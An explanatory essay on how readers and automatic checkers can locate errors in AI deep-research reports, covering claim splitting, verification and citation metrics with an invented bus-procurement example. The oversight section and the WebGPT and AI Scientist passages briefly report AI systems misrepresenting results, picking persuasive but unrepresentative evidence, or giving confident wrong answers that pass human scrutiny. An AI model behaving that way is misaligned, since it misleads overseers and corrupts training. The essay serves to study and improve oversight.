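# Making errors locatable in AI answers that merge many sources

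## What it means for an error to be locatable

An error in a synthesized answer is locatable if a reader can find the wrong sentence, and see how the error got there, in the time they have. A synthesized answer is a text that a language model writes by merging material from several sources. Many now come from deep research agents, which search the web over many steps and then write a report with citations. OpenAI, Google, Perplexity and other companies offer these agents, and people use them to survey a scientific literature or work out what customers complain about, for example. A report can contain hundreds of statements. If one is wrong and the conclusion depends on it, the whole report is misleading, yet the wrong sentence looks just like the sentences around it.

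### From a question to a report

Yu, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking and Error Analysis of Deep Search and Deep Research LLM Agents*, describe such an agent with only three actions: search, fetch and stop. A search returns a ranked list of results, each with a title, an address and a snippet of text, and a fetch returns the content of one page. Given a question q, the agent moves between searching and fetching until it stops. It then writes the report r from the question and the pool of evidence it has gathered, D = {d₁, …, dₙ}, so that r = f(q, D). Chen, Faria and colleagues, in *DR Tulu 2*, report that a single run often requires hundreds of searches.

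Most of what matters to a reader happens inside f, where the model extracts facts from the pages, merges those that bear on the same point, chooses between those that conflict, and turns the result into prose. Wu (2026), in *Redesigning and Auditing Deep Research Writing for Faithful Reports*, built a writing component that takes these operations one at a time. It extracts facts from each source, maps them to an outline, and drafts each section from claims that are still linked to their source. When Wu put this component into three existing systems and changed nothing else, hallucinations (statements that the evidence does not support) fell by a factor of 2.6 to 4.5. So much of the problem seems to arise after the search, when the system already has the right pages.

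Some systems also divide the work among several agents. *LongCat-DeepResearch Technical Report* (Liu, 2026) describes a system in which planning agents draw up a research plan, research agents then investigate and draft their own sections in parallel, and particular sections are revised based on a review of the assembled report. No agent in such a system needs to have read everything the report relies on.

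A claim, in what follows, is a statement in the answer that a reader can check as true or false on its own. Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026), in *DeepFact*, note that a report may hold hundreds of claims and that verifying a single one can take hours. Sheer number is only part of the difficulty, though. Hagar, Agustianto and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Not Wrong, But Untrue*, put reporters' questions about a collection of 300 documents to ChatGPT, Gemini and NotebookLM, and found hallucinations in 12 of 40 answers. Few of these were invented names or wrong figures. More often a tool had turned a senator's opinion into a plain fact, or had described a document's intended audience with no basis in the text. Such errors sound plausible and fit the story that the reader expects, which makes them harder to spot than a wrong date. (The sample is small, one person did the coding, and the tools date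 from mid-2025, so the kind of error is more informative here than the rate.)

Citations are not enough to make an error locatable. *Cited but Not Verified* (2026) found that 14 models gave working links to relevant pages but did worst on factual accuracy. Some errors are also not visible in the answer at all. In *Carnot*, Russo, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) imagine an analyst who asks for the main complaints about a product and receives a polished paragraph reporting only minor ones. The analyst cannot tell from the paragraph whether the system left out the documents with the serious complaints.

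### An invented example

In an invented example, a city asks a deep research agent whether to replace its diesel buses with battery buses. The agent reads five sources: the city's own operations report (source 1), a manufacturer's range test (source 2), a cost study (source 3), a trade magazine (source 4) and a consultant's briefing (source 5). It recommends battery buses on all the city's routes and supports this with 12 claims.

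| No. | Claim in the answer | Sources cited |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The city runs 18 bus routes. | 1 |
| 2 | The longest route needs 220 km a day. | 1 |
| 3 | A battery bus costs more to buy than a diesel bus. | 3 |
| 4 | Electricity costs less per kilometre than diesel. | 3 |
| 5 | Battery buses need less maintenance. | 3 |
| 6 | Over its lifetime a battery bus costs less in total. | 3 |
| 7 | A battery bus runs 250 km on one charge in winter. | 2, 4, 5 |
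| 8 | Several cities of similar size already run battery buses. | 5 |
| 9 | The depot has room and power for the chargers. | 1 |
| 10 | Battery buses emit no exhaust in the street. | 4 |
| 11 | Battery buses are quieter than diesel buses. | 4 |
| 12 | Two manufacturers can deliver within a year. | 5 |

Claim 7 is wrong. Source 2 gives a range of 250 km in mild weather and has no winter figure. Sources 4 and 5 copied their passages on range from source 2, including the mild-weather condition, so all three citations rest on one test. The other 11 claims are true. A bus with a range of 250 km can cover the longest route with 30 km to spare, but if cold weather cuts the range by more than 12 percent, the bus won't reach the depot and the recommendation fails for that route.

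### The definition, and three things it is easily confused with

An error is locatable if a given reader can trace it to a particular claim, and to the step that produced it, within a given time. An engineer who has run electric vehicles through a winter may find an error in a claim about them within a minute. A councillor with fifteen minutes before a vote may never reach that claim, in which case the error is not locatable for the councillor. One can measure locatability by giving many readers a text with a known error and counting how many find it in the time allowed.

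Rasheed, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) come close to this idea in *From Fluent to Verifiable*. They argue that the main work in using a machine-written report is tracing which passage supports which sentence, rather than reading. They propose to measure "audit effort", the average number of minutes an expert needs to verify a claim when given the claim, its chain of evidence and the cited sources. But this measure leaves out the time spent choosing which claim to verify, and picking the right one is a large part of the job with 12 claims and even more so with 300.

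Accuracy differs from locatability because it depends on how few errors an answer has, not on who reads it. An answer with four small errors that any reader would catch may do less harm than one with a single uncaught error that reverses the advice. A correct final answer is also weak evidence that the claims leading to it are correct. In *Where Do Deep-Research Agents Go Wrong?*, Wang, Feng and colleagues (2026) collected 2,790 runs of research agents, split each run into segments, and had experts mark the segments in which the agent relied on a mistaken or unsupported judgment. Of the runs that ended in the right answer, 36.9 percent contained at least one such segment.

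Detection means knowing that something is wrong without knowing where. Wang and colleagues gave 1,000 of the flawed runs to language models and asked them to mark the bad segments. The best combination of model and method reached an F1 score, which balances false alarms against misses, of 54.9 out of 100. It identified the first bad segment in only 24.1 percent of runs. In one run, the agent had to find a snooker match from a list of conditions, one of which concerned the year the losing player turned professional. It settled early on the wrong match and later used the winner's year to satisfy the condition on the loser. Most of the simpler auditing methods flagged the mix-up over the year but missed the premature choice of match. Someone following their advice would correct the year and keep the wrong match. These auditors were models, but a human reader who only senses that something is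 off is in the same position.

An explanation gives a plausible account of the reasoning, but it can be plausible and still contain the error. For example, the agent might add to claim 7 that the 250 km range exceeds the 220 km of the longest route, so every route is within range. The arithmetic is correct, but it does not help the reader find the mistake. Rasheed and colleagues discuss a real case from The AI Scientist, a system that runs machine-learning experiments and writes papers about them. The task was to make training more efficient without losing accuracy. The experiment raised accuracy but used 23 percent more computation and 18 percent more time, yet the finished paper presented the result as improved efficiency. Outside evaluators spent hours in the code and logs working out what had happened. The logs recorded what the system had run, but not why it took higher accuracy as evidence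 of greater efficiency.

### Where errors enter

The definition requires identifying the step that produced the error because the remedy depends on that step. Huang and colleagues sort errors in research reports by three stages of work and illustrate each with examples, most of them from real reports.

Collection errors arise when the agent gathers its sources. For example, a report on HIV prevention stated that 75 percent of American participants in a 2024 trial preferred an injection to daily pills. The press release it cited mentioned neither the trial nor the figure, and the trial was still running. To fix this, someone has to find a source for the claim or drop it.

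Analysis errors occur when the agent has a suitable source but misreads it or combines it wrongly with others. For example, a report on language learning stated that positive emotions went with higher engagement while negative ones reduced participation. The underlying study had found a strong correlation, but it treated emotions as a single quantity and did not separate positive from negative. Rereading the study is enough to correct this error.

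The agent makes a generalization error when it extends a sound finding beyond its limits. Huang and colleagues deliberately created one for their tests by altering a sentence about a study of 245 learners. The study had found persistence to be among the factors associated with better listening scores, but the altered sentence called it the primary factor and said motivation and age had little influence. Restoring the lost qualification corrects this kind of error.

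Claim 7 is a generalization error, since the agent applied a mild-weather figure to winter. The example also has a weakness in collection, because three sources that copy one another look like three confirmations. Real agents seem prone to this. In *Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?*, Zhan, Fan and colleagues (2026) sorted the passages retrieved by six agents into groups with similar content. All six agents ignored small groups more often than large groups of comparable relevance. Material that many pages repeat is therefore more likely to get into the report, whether or not the pages are independent.

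Wang and colleagues counted bad segments by the kind of work the agent was doing. They found that 2.9 percent of retrieval segments were bad, compared with 60.5 percent of segments in which the agent decided between candidates and 51.8 percent of those in which it wrote up its answer. Their tasks mostly had short answers, so the exact rates may not carry over to long reports. *FIRE-Bench* (2026), which tests whether agents can rediscover published scientific findings, found a partly similar pattern, with most errors coming from planning the research and forming the conclusion. A reader who confirms that the sources exist and look respectable has therefore checked the part of the work where errors are least common.

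### A simple model of the search

Suppose one claim in an answer is wrong and it matters. For a reader to find it, three things have to happen, and their probabilities multiply:

P(find) = P(check) × P(reach) × P(recognize)

P(check) is the chance that the reader checks anything. P(reach) is the chance that a reader who checks gets to the bad claim before time runs out. P(recognize) is the chance that a reader who reaches the bad claim sees that it is bad.

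The middle term, P(reach), is the easiest to calculate. If a check takes c minutes and the reader has T minutes, the reader can make k = T/c checks, rounded down. With n claims in random order, P(reach) = k/n. In the bus example, there are 12 claims, a check takes 5 minutes and the councillor has 15 minutes, so the councillor can make three checks and has a 3/12, or 25 percent, chance of reaching the bad claim. With three checks in a report of 300 claims, the chance would be 1 percent.

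The reader could instead check claims in order of importance and risk. Huang and colleagues faced a similar problem when they had few expert hours for long reports. They had each claim scored for importance, from 1 for irrelevant to 5 for a claim the main conclusion depends on, and had an automatic checker flag claims that looked unsupported. The experts then saw mostly important claims, with the suspicious ones over-represented. In the bus example, the recommendation would fall if claim 2, 6, 7 or 9 were false. A reader who checks only these four, in random order, reaches claim 7 with probability 3/4. If the order also reflects risk, claim 7 comes first, because it alone contains a condition ("in winter") that its sources lack, and the probability of reaching it is 1.

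Checking claims in a better order helps only if readers check at all and recognize the error when they reach it. Suppose half of all readers check anything, and those who reach claim 7, which contains the error, recognize it 60 percent of the time. Both numbers are made up, but it would be rash to assume a much higher recognition rate, since PhD-level specialists in the DeepFact study, working unaided, judged only 60.8 percent of test claims correctly. Random checking then finds the error 7.5 percent of the time, checking the four important claims first finds it 22.5 percent of the time, and the best possible order finds it 30 percent of the time. Quicker checks have the same 30 percent limit, but a link to the exact passage that cut each check to two and a half minutes would double the random figure to 15 percent.

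A bad ranking is worse than none, because a reader who trusts it may have no chance of finding the error, as when claim 7 is wrong but ranked tenth. This is a risk when the model that wrote the claims also ranks them, since whatever led it to write "in winter" may also lead it to treat that claim as safe.

It also matters which error the reader finds. Suppose claims 10 and 11 were wrong too, for three errors in all. A reader who checked three claims at random would have a 62 percent chance of finding at least one error, provided they recognized it, but still only a 25 percent chance of checking claim 7. A reader who found an error would probably correct a claim about noise or exhaust and wrongly think the checking was done.

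### Why overseers need to find errors

Sometimes the reader is a developer deciding how the model will behave in future. Developers train models by reward. The model produces an answer, a person or an automatic grader scores it, and an algorithm adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. Chen and colleagues train research agents this way, using questions paired with verifiers, which are procedures for scoring the answers. Some widely used methods sample several answers to the same question and reinforce those that score above the group's average.

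People who rate answers can reward only what they can check. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) sets out Google DeepMind's plans for preventing severe harm from advanced AI. One danger it describes is a system that gives confident answers that stand up to human scrutiny, although the system knows, in a broad sense of the word, that they are incorrect. Shah and colleagues therefore plan to improve people's ability to oversee the model first, and then use that oversight to train it.

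The bus example shows the mechanism on a small scale, and the mechanism does not depend on the model knowing anything. Suppose the agent writes four answers. Three contain claim 7 and recommend battery buses everywhere. The fourth keeps the words "in mild weather" and advises diesel on the longest route until someone has a winter figure. A rater who does not reach claim 7 may well prefer the firmer advice and give scores of 8, 8, 8 and 6. The average is 7.5, so training strengthens each of the three wrong answers by half a point and weakens the careful one by a point and a half. A rater who locates the error might give 3, 3, 3 and 8. The average is then 4.25, so the same procedure strengthens the careful answer by 3.75 points.

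## Splitting an answer into claims that can be checked

To find the wrong claim in a report, people need a list of its claims. The bus example came with such a list, but real reports are written in paragraphs. Most automatic systems use a method called decompose-then-verify. They split the text into separate claims, look for evidence on each one, and pass the claim and evidence to a checker, a model that judges whether a source supports a claim. How a system splits the text matters because a bad split can hide an error.

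### The steps, applied to one passage

Suppose the bus report contains this passage: "Range should not be a worry. The new buses run 250 km on one charge in winter, and our longest route needs 220 km a day."

A full system starts by selecting the sentences that a reader could check. It drops "Range should not be a worry" because that is an opinion. In *VeriScore*, Song, Kim and Iyyer object that earlier methods skipped this step and treated every statement as verifiable. The system then resolves ambiguity. For example, "the new buses" could mean any buses the city might buy, but the surrounding text shows that they are battery buses. Next, the system decontextualizes each sentence, rewriting it so that it keeps its meaning when read alone. "Our longest route" becomes "the longest of the city's 18 bus routes". The system splits the result into a claim about range and a claim about the route,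 and retrieves evidence for each. The checker gives a verdict on each claim, and the system adds up the verdicts, which should come to one supported claim out of two in this example.

Decontextualization is easy to get slightly wrong. Microsoft's blog post *Claimify*, about the system of that name, gives the example of a sentence saying that the World Trade Organization has supported trade barriers when member countries failed to meet their obligations. If the extracted claim says only that the organization "has supported trade barriers", a checker will find plenty of evidence that it tries to reduce them, and will probably reject a true statement. In the bus report, dropping "in winter" has the opposite effect and makes the false claim about range look true.

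### Factual precision

The usual way to add up the verdicts is factual precision, the number of supported claims divided by the number of all claims. Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FACTSCORE*, gave the measure its best-known form. For an answer y with a set of atomic facts A, and a knowledge source C:

f(y) = (1/|A|) × Σ 1[C supports a], summed over every fact a in A

The term 1[…] equals 1 if the source supports the fact and 0 if it does not. An atomic fact is a short sentence that conveys one piece of information. Min and colleagues preferred this unit to whole sentences because 40 percent of ChatGPT's sentences mixed supported and unsupported facts. They paid freelancers to check machine-written biographies against Wikipedia. ChatGPT scored 58 percent, and Perplexity, which could search the web, scored 71 percent. Each biography cost about $4 to check, so they also built an automatic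 version that estimated the human scores with an error below 2 percent.

A year later, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2024) introduced SAFE, in which a language model checks each fact by running web searches. On about 16,000 facts, SAFE agreed with human annotators 72 percent of the time. In a sample of 100 disagreements, SAFE was right in 76. It also cost less than a twentieth as much as the annotators. The chatbots in these studies are long out of date, but researchers still use both the measure and the biographies.

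The formula rests on three assumptions that Min and colleagues state: nobody could dispute whether the source supports a fact, all facts matter equally, and the information in the source does not conflict. Biographies checked against Wikipedia come reasonably close to meeting these assumptions, but a deep research report does not, since its sources often disagree and some of its claims matter far more than others. The bus report scores 11/12, or 92 percent, and it would score the same if the one error concerned noise instead of range. A report can also raise its score by including fewer claims. The list of verdicts is therefore more useful than the score for finding an error.

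### Claimify, and the sentences it leaves out

*Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (Metropolitansky and Larson, 2025) presents Claimify, which was built to make the list of claims more reliable. Given a question and an answer, Claimify splits the answer into sentences and gives a language model each sentence along with its neighbours. In the selection stage, the model keeps only the checkable part of the sentence. In the disambiguation stage, it looks for words with an unclear reference and for grammar that allows two readings. It may choose one reading only if a group of readers would probably agree on it. The last stage produces standalone claims, with square brackets around any words the model inferred from context.

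If an ambiguity remains, Claimify leaves out the whole sentence, including any part that is clear. Microsoft gives an example from a machine-written overview. In a passage on flooding in Derna, Libya, one sentence said that the U.N. had found that contaminated water made many residents ill, "highlighting the need for improved water management". Claimify extracted nothing from it, not even the statement about illness, because it is unclear whether the U.N. highlighted that need or the writer added it. This rule sensibly avoids verdicts on claims the writer may not have meant to make. But it also leaves some checkable statements without a verdict, and a reader who doesn't see that the system skipped a sentence may assume the sentence passed.

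Metropolitansky and Larson compared Claimify with other methods on 396 answers from Microsoft Copilot, using GPT-4o throughout. The original text supported 99 percent of Claimify's claims. VeriScore did equally well on this, but its claims covered 56 percent of the checkable information in the answers, compared with 88 percent for Claimify.

Their test of decontextualization is more revealing. For each claim, they had the model write a second version with as much context as possible, searched for evidence on both versions, and compared the verdicts. They counted missing context as harmful if adding it changed the verdict. With Google as the search engine, the verdicts differed for 11.5 percent of Claimify's claims and for 12 to 13 percent of the other methods' claims. Some of these differences may have arisen only because the two searches happened to return different evidence. Still, even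 the best method seems to lose important context fairly often.

Manual checks of splitting have had more reassuring results. *Factcheck-Bench* (2023) found that people and ChatGPT divided 211 of 277 sentences into the same number of claims. *VetScore* (2026), a study of answers to veterinary questions, reports faults in 11 of 120 split segments, most often a slight change in meaning. Correcting the faulty splits changed the scores by only 0.07 on average. But claim 7 in the bus report is wrong because of two words, and a similarly slight change during splitting could easily remove them.

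### How a split can hide the error

Suppose a system splits claim 7 into "A battery bus runs 250 km on one charge" and "Battery buses run in winter". A checker may well accept the first part because the manufacturer's test gives the figure of 250 km. If the consultant's briefing mentions cities that run battery buses all year, the checker also accepts the second part and misses the error in the original claim.

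A unit that is too large can hide the same error. If the report puts range, noise and exhaust into one sentence, the checker has to judge three claims at once, two of which are true. *CREDENCE* (2026) describes how strong evidence for two parts of a claim can outweigh evidence against the third, so that the checker accepts the whole claim.

| What the checker receives | Possible verdict | Factual precision of the bus report |
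|---|---|---|
| Claim 7 as it stands | Not supported | 11/12 = 92% |
| Claim 7 split into range and season | Both parts supported | 13/13 = 100% |
| Claims 7, 10 and 11 as one sentence | Supported | 10/10 = 100% |

The report is equally wrong in all three rows. Huang (2025) notes in *DecMetrics* that two models that split the same text into different numbers of claims will give it different scores. Huang also proposes testing a split for completeness by checking whether the pieces together still imply the original claim. The split in the second row fails this test, because a bus that can run 250 km on one charge and can run in winter may not be able to run 250 km on one charge in winter.

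Dey and Collomosse (2026), in *The Warrant Gap*, studied this kind of failure by having small language models break claims into fixed slots (who, what, when, where, why and how) and look for evidence on each slot separately. One resulting error, which they call patchwork aggregation, occurs when each document supports one part of the claim but the documents do not all describe the same situation. Judging the slots separately reduced accuracy by up to 27.6 percentage points compared with asking the model about the claim directly.

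Their repair keeps the slots but compares the evidence with the full claim before deciding the verdict. Across the ten cases where slots had reduced accuracy, this recovered 53 percent of the loss. A further step can reject a claim when no short passage strongly supports all of it. This step would matter for claim 7, since no passage in the five sources gives a winter range.

Rigid slots seem to be the main cause of the loss on short claims. When Dey and Collomosse let the model split each claim into as many atomic facts as it needed, most of that loss disappeared, and in one case accuracy rose from 88.7 to 93.3 percent. Asking directly was also worse than its accuracy suggested. In one test a model gave the right verdict 67 percent of the time, but when it answered "supported", the passage it cited backed the full claim in only 30 percent of cases.

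### How fine the pieces should be

Splitting has no natural stopping point. Metropolitansky and Larson point out that "California and New York implemented a plastic bag ban" contains a claim about each state and also the claim that California exists. They left atomicity out of their criteria for this reason, and because earlier studies had not found that smaller claims reliably improve checking.

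To examine why those studies disagreed, Hu, Long and Wang (2024), in *Decomposition Dilemmas*, ran several splitting methods with several checkers. They found that splitting tended to help weak checkers and hurt strong ones. On claims from Wikipedia, the method that split most finely raised a weak checker's balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on supported and on unsupported claims) from 54.8 to 56.9 percent, but lowered a stronger checker's from 80.0 to 71.1 percent.

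They explain this as a trade-off. Let A(k) be a checker's accuracy on text of complexity k, with kₒ for the original text and k_d for the simpler pieces. Let e be the chance that retrieval goes wrong for the original, and E the combined chance of error from splitting the text and retrieving evidence for all the pieces. Then:

gain from splitting = A(k_d) × (1 − E) − A(kₒ) × (1 − e)

In an invented example, e is 5 percent and E is 15 percent. If a weak checker's accuracy rises from 70 percent on whole texts to 85 percent on pieces, its overall accuracy rises from 66.5 to 72.3 percent, so splitting helps. If a strong checker's accuracy rises only from 88 to 92 percent, its overall accuracy falls from 83.6 to 78.2 percent, because the small gain from simpler text doesn't offset the extra errors.

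Some of those errors come from the split itself. Hu and colleagues found pieces with vague pronouns, needless repetition, altered meanings, and missing links such as "because" or "more than". They also joined sentences from chatbot answers into 3,000 texts of one to nine sentences and had GPT-4o split each text into a set number of pieces. At every length, the best result came from splitting the text into no more pieces than it had sentences.

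Lu, Ziems and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Decomposition for Optimal Claim Verification*, tried to match the size of the pieces to the checker. They define atomicity as log₂ of the number of facts in a piece. One of their checkers was most confident at atomicity 0 (one fact) and another at 2 (four facts). They then trained a small model to decide whether to split each piece further. This method, dynamic decomposition, rewards the model for splits that increase the checker's confidence, which they measure as the gap between the probabilities the checker assigns to "true" and "false".

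On a scale from 0 to 1, confidence rose by 0.07 on average and accuracy by 0.12, but the accuracy figure applies only to claims from Perplexity. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that on claims from ChatGPT, confidence rose with almost no gain in accuracy. The results look worse still for ChatGPT claims containing four facts, where their training method gave the highest confidence and the lowest accuracy of the five methods compared in all three set-ups.

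In *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification*, Magomere, Kochkina and colleagues (2026) used a broader reward. Their splitting model writes out its reasoning before producing claims, including a step that identifies relationships such as cause, comparison and negation so that the claims preserve them. The reward depends partly on whether the checker reaches the right verdict and partly on quality criteria, including whether each claim keeps necessary qualifiers such as "in winter". With this training, a model with 8 billion parameters did about as well as a 405-billion-parameter model without it (F1 scores of 71.8 and 71.1). When they removed the quality criteria and the initial training on good examples, the model began producing larger claims and did worse on unfamiliar data.

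They also showed how many errors can be missed when the pieces are large. On long Copilot answers, dynamic decomposition produced fewer than two pieces per answer and identified only 8 percent of the answers that contained an unsupported claim. The model of Magomere and colleagues produced about 31 pieces per answer and identified 50 percent. The two methods used different checkers, so the size of the pieces may not explain the whole gap. Dynamic decomposition still got the higher F1 score on these answers, 67.6 against 59.2, because it accepted nearly all the good ones. Choosing a method by F1 score would therefore have favored the one that missed 92 percent of the bad answers.

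Combining the verdicts into one score can undo the benefit of splitting. Hu and colleagues, for example, take the harmonic mean of the checker's scores and accept the text if the result is above 0.5. If three pieces score 0.95 and the fourth scores 0.30, the mean is 0.62 and the text passes. A reader who saw the four scores separately would know to check the fourth piece.

### Why some checkers keep whole sentences

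One reason to leave sentences whole is that checking them takes less computation. *MiniCheck* (2024), which introduced a small checker that others still use, reports that sentences typically contained two to four atomic facts, so splitting them meant two to four times as much computation. Splitting made almost no difference to GPT-4's accuracy and had mixed effects on smaller checkers, so *MiniCheck* advises against it until it brings a clear benefit.

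Splitting sentences into smaller claims can also cause more false alarms, which take up readers' limited time. Suppose a checker is right about any piece of text 95 percent of the time, and its mistakes are independent. If it judges sentences whole, it will wrongly reject 5 percent of the true ones. If it splits each sentence into four parts and requires all four to pass, it will wrongly reject 18.5 percent.

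Splitting also makes retrieval harder. *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification* (2026) found that splitting raised F1 by 0.06 on one dataset when each piece had its own evidence. When all the pieces shared the same evidence, the benefit vanished, and on another dataset F1 fell by 0.07. *Think Right, Not More* (2025), a study of numerical claims, found that breaking them into yes-or-no questions made checking less accurate, mainly because some questions led the model away from the central fact.

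These results mostly concern the accuracy of the final verdict, and splitting probably helps less with that as checkers improve. But splitting also helps readers locate errors. When even a perfect checker rejects a forty-word sentence as a whole, the reader still has to work out which part is wrong. A reasonable compromise is to check the whole sentence, so that conditions like "in winter" stay attached, and also check each part, so that the checker doesn't miss one false part among true ones. This takes more computation than either method alone, but a system could reserve it for the most important claims.

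### Claims that exist only in the synthesis

Some claims in a report appear in none of its sources. The model produces them by comparing, counting or generalizing across what it has read, and no single passage can confirm them.

Suppose the bus report says "battery buses cost less" than diesel buses, taking the lifetime cost of each from a different study. Splitting this comparison gives two cost figures, and both may match their sources exactly. The comparison still fails if only one study includes the price of chargers. The list of claims therefore also needs to include that the two figures measure the same thing, although the report never states this.

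Claims about a group raise a similar problem. Microsoft gives the example of a sentence stating that cars and trucks are the largest source of greenhouse gases from transportation. The sentence is about cars and trucks together, so splitting it into one claim about cars and another about trucks produces two claims that the sentence does not support.

A claim that "most studies find" something is even harder to check. Suppose an agent reads nine winter tests of battery buses and reports that most of them found a range above 220 km. To check this, a reader needs the list of tests, the result of each, and the rule by which the agent chose them. If the agent counted five tests above 220 km but misread one of them, the correct count is four and the claim is false, even though the other eight readings are right. If the agent found only the tests that manufacturers chose to publish, "most studies"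 could be wrong even with all nine readings right.

Existing tests are a poor measure of how well checkers handle claims that combine several pieces of information. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *What Do Claim Verification Datasets Actually Test?*, had GPT-4o-mini write out its reasoning for examples from nine widely used datasets, and analysed about 24,000 of the results. Most examples required only finding a passage that stated or contradicted the claim. Far fewer required combining information, although about half the examples in one dataset did. A checker can therefore score well even if it is poor at combining information. In one case, a checker with 7 billion parameters rejected the claim that water boils at 100°C because the document gave the temperature as 212°F.

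Better splitting cannot fully solve this, because most systems work sentence by sentence. Magomere and colleagues acknowledge that their method may miss relationships that span several sentences or a whole document. It would help if, while writing the report, the agent recorded how it reached each such claim, including which figures it compared, which studies it counted, and how it classified each study. Otherwise, a reader who doubts a claim about "most" studies has to repeat the search.

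## Which source supports each claim

Once a reader has the list of claims, the citations should show where to check each one. They do this only if the cited source supports the claim, and careful readers can disagree about whether it does unless they share a definition of "support".

### The "according to" test

Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models*, proposed a standard that much later work has adopted, "attributable to identified sources". Let s be a claim that a reader can understand on its own, t the time at which someone makes it, and P the cited parts of a source. P supports s if a generic hearer would, with a chosen level of confidence, affirm this sentence:

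"According to P, s" (with s interpreted at time t)

The time matters because the truth of a claim such as "George Harrison died over 15 years ago" depends on the date. If a sentence such as "he was 25 years old" makes no sense alone, the test applies to a version rewritten to make sense without its context. If the meaning is still unclear even in context, the sentence fails the test.

A source can support a claim without stating it word for word. A page that dates Harrison's birth to February 1943 and his first solo album to November 1968 supports the claim that he was 25 when the album came out. It is harder to judge whether a page that lists the running times of three *Lord of the Rings* films as 178, 179 and 201 minutes supports the claim that the trilogy lasts 558 minutes. The reader has to know that these three films make up the trilogy and assume that all the figures are for the cinema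 versions. Rashkin and colleagues expected people to differ on such cases and had five annotators judge each example.

They also asked the annotators not to count a sentence as fully attributable if it was misleadingly worded, left out important context or changed a slight detail. Claim 7 in the bus report fails this standard, because nobody who has read the manufacturer's test would agree that "according to the test, a battery bus runs 250 km on one charge in winter". The annotators had to decide whether they understood a sentence before they saw its source, since people who can see the source tend to fill in whatever the sentence leaves out. A reader who opens the range test, sees "250 km" and moves on may be making a similar mistake.

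### Citation recall and citation precision

Liu, Zhang and Liang (2023), in *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines*, turned this test into two measures for a whole answer:

citation recall = claims that their citations fully support / all claims about the outside world

citation precision = (F + J) / N

N is the number of citations in the answer, and F is the number that fully support their claim on their own. J counts citations that each support part of a claim, when no single citation supports all of it but together they do. Without J, a system would lose points for combining sources. In Liu and colleagues' example, a sentence says that cycling improves cardiovascular health and lowers cholesterol, and cites a separate page for each benefit.

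Suppose the bus report also contains claim 13, that a battery bus can cover the city's longest route on one charge in mild weather. This claim depends on both the length of the route, from source 1, and the range of the bus, from source 2.

| Claim | Sources cited | Supported by all of them together? | Citations that count |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2. The longest route needs 220 km a day. | 1 | Yes | 1 of 1 |
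| 7. A battery bus runs 250 km on one charge in winter. | 2, 4, 5 | No | 0 of 3 |
| 13. In mild weather, a battery bus can cover the longest route on one charge. | 1, 2 | Yes | 2 of 2 |

For these three claims, recall is 2/3 (67 percent) and precision is 3/6 (50 percent). For the original 12 claims, assuming the sources support all the others, recall is 11/12 (92 percent) and precision is 11/14 (79 percent). Liu and colleagues point out that an answer citing every page on the internet for every claim would have high recall, but its citations would be useless to a reader. Low precision wastes readers' time because they open pages that don't help.

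Gao, Yen and colleagues (2023), in *Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations*, built an automatic version that many researchers have used since. A checker φ returns 1 if a text supports a claim s and 0 if it does not. If C is the set of passages cited for s, then s counts towards recall when φ(C, s) = 1. A citation c is irrelevant, and lowers precision, when both of these hold:

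φ(c, s) = 0 and φ(C without c, s) = 1

In words, c does not support the claim alone, and the other citations support it without c. On the three claims above, the formula gives the same precision as before. But suppose the agent also cites the trade magazine (source 4) for claim 13. The magazine repeats the figure from the range test, so either source can be removed without loss, and the formula marks both as irrelevant. Precision falls to 2/7 (29 percent), while Liu and colleagues' formula gives 4/7 (57 percent). Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their rule handles partial support badly. *On the Capacity of Citation Generation by Large Language Models* (2024) objects that this rule may penalize answers with many citations too heavily, and that some sentences need no citation. Liu and colleagues disagree that some sentences need no citation, since what is obvious to one reader may not be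 to another.

### Early systems that cited their sources

In 2021, OpenAI trained a version of GPT-3 to search the web, open pages and save quotations from them. The model then wrote its answer from the question and those quotations. *WebGPT* (Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, 2021) explains that this made the model easier to train with human ratings, because raters found it hard to judge whether a technical claim was true but much easier to judge whether quotations supported it. People preferred the system's answers to those of human demonstrators 56 percent of the time. The paper also warns that the procedure encouraged the model to pick quotations that raters would find convincing, even if those quotations represented the evidence unfairly.

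*Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes* (Menick, Trebacz and colleagues, 2022) introduced DeepMind's GopherCite a few months later. The model wrote a short answer and then a quotation to support it, and the software restricted the quotation to exact text from the document. Raters judged its answers both plausible and supported for 80 percent of factual questions and 67 percent of requests for explanations. When the system declined to answer the third of questions on which its confidence was lowest, the figures for the rest rose to 90 and 80 percent.

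Commercial products did worse. Liu and colleagues audited Bing Chat, NeevaAI, Perplexity and YouChat in early 2023 with 1,450 queries each. On average, citations fully supported 51.5 percent of sentences, and 74.5 percent of citations supported the sentence they were attached to. Answers that people rated as more useful tended to have less accurate citations. Liu and colleagues suspect this happened because some systems copied closely from their sources, which kept the citations accurate but added material the user hadn't asked for.

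### Support, truth and relevance

A claim can be false even when its source supports it, because support depends only on whether the claim matches the source. Suppose the city lengthened its longest route to 260 km after it published its operations report. Claim 2 would still match source 1, so a checker that compared the two would miss the error. A reader would need the source's date or a newer source to notice it. This is why Rashkin and colleagues leave source quality to separate measures.

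A true claim can also lack support. Battery buses are quieter than diesel buses, but if the agent had cited the cost study for this and the study did not mention noise, the citation would fail. That claim would need a better source, whereas the outdated claim about the route needs a new figure. *CompareDR* (2026), a test of research reports, therefore has its automatic judge give two verdicts on each claim: one on the citation, based only on the sources originally cited, and one on the fact, for which it may use any evidence supplied. The judge may not treat a page that failed to load as evidence against the claim.

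Relevance is much weaker than support, since a page only has to cover the same topic to be relevant. All three sources for claim 7 are relevant. Readers can often see this from the titles alone, which may make the claim look well founded.

### When the system attaches the citation

A system can cite while it writes, add citations to a finished draft, or select passages first and write only from those. If it adds citations afterwards, it may write the draft from the model's memory and then look for sources that fit. Gao and colleagues tested an extreme case in 2023 by having ChatGPT answer without sources and then attaching the best-matching passage to each statement. The answers were almost as correct as those written from five retrieved passages (38.3 against 40.4 percent), but citation recall was 26.7 percent, compared with 73.6 percent.

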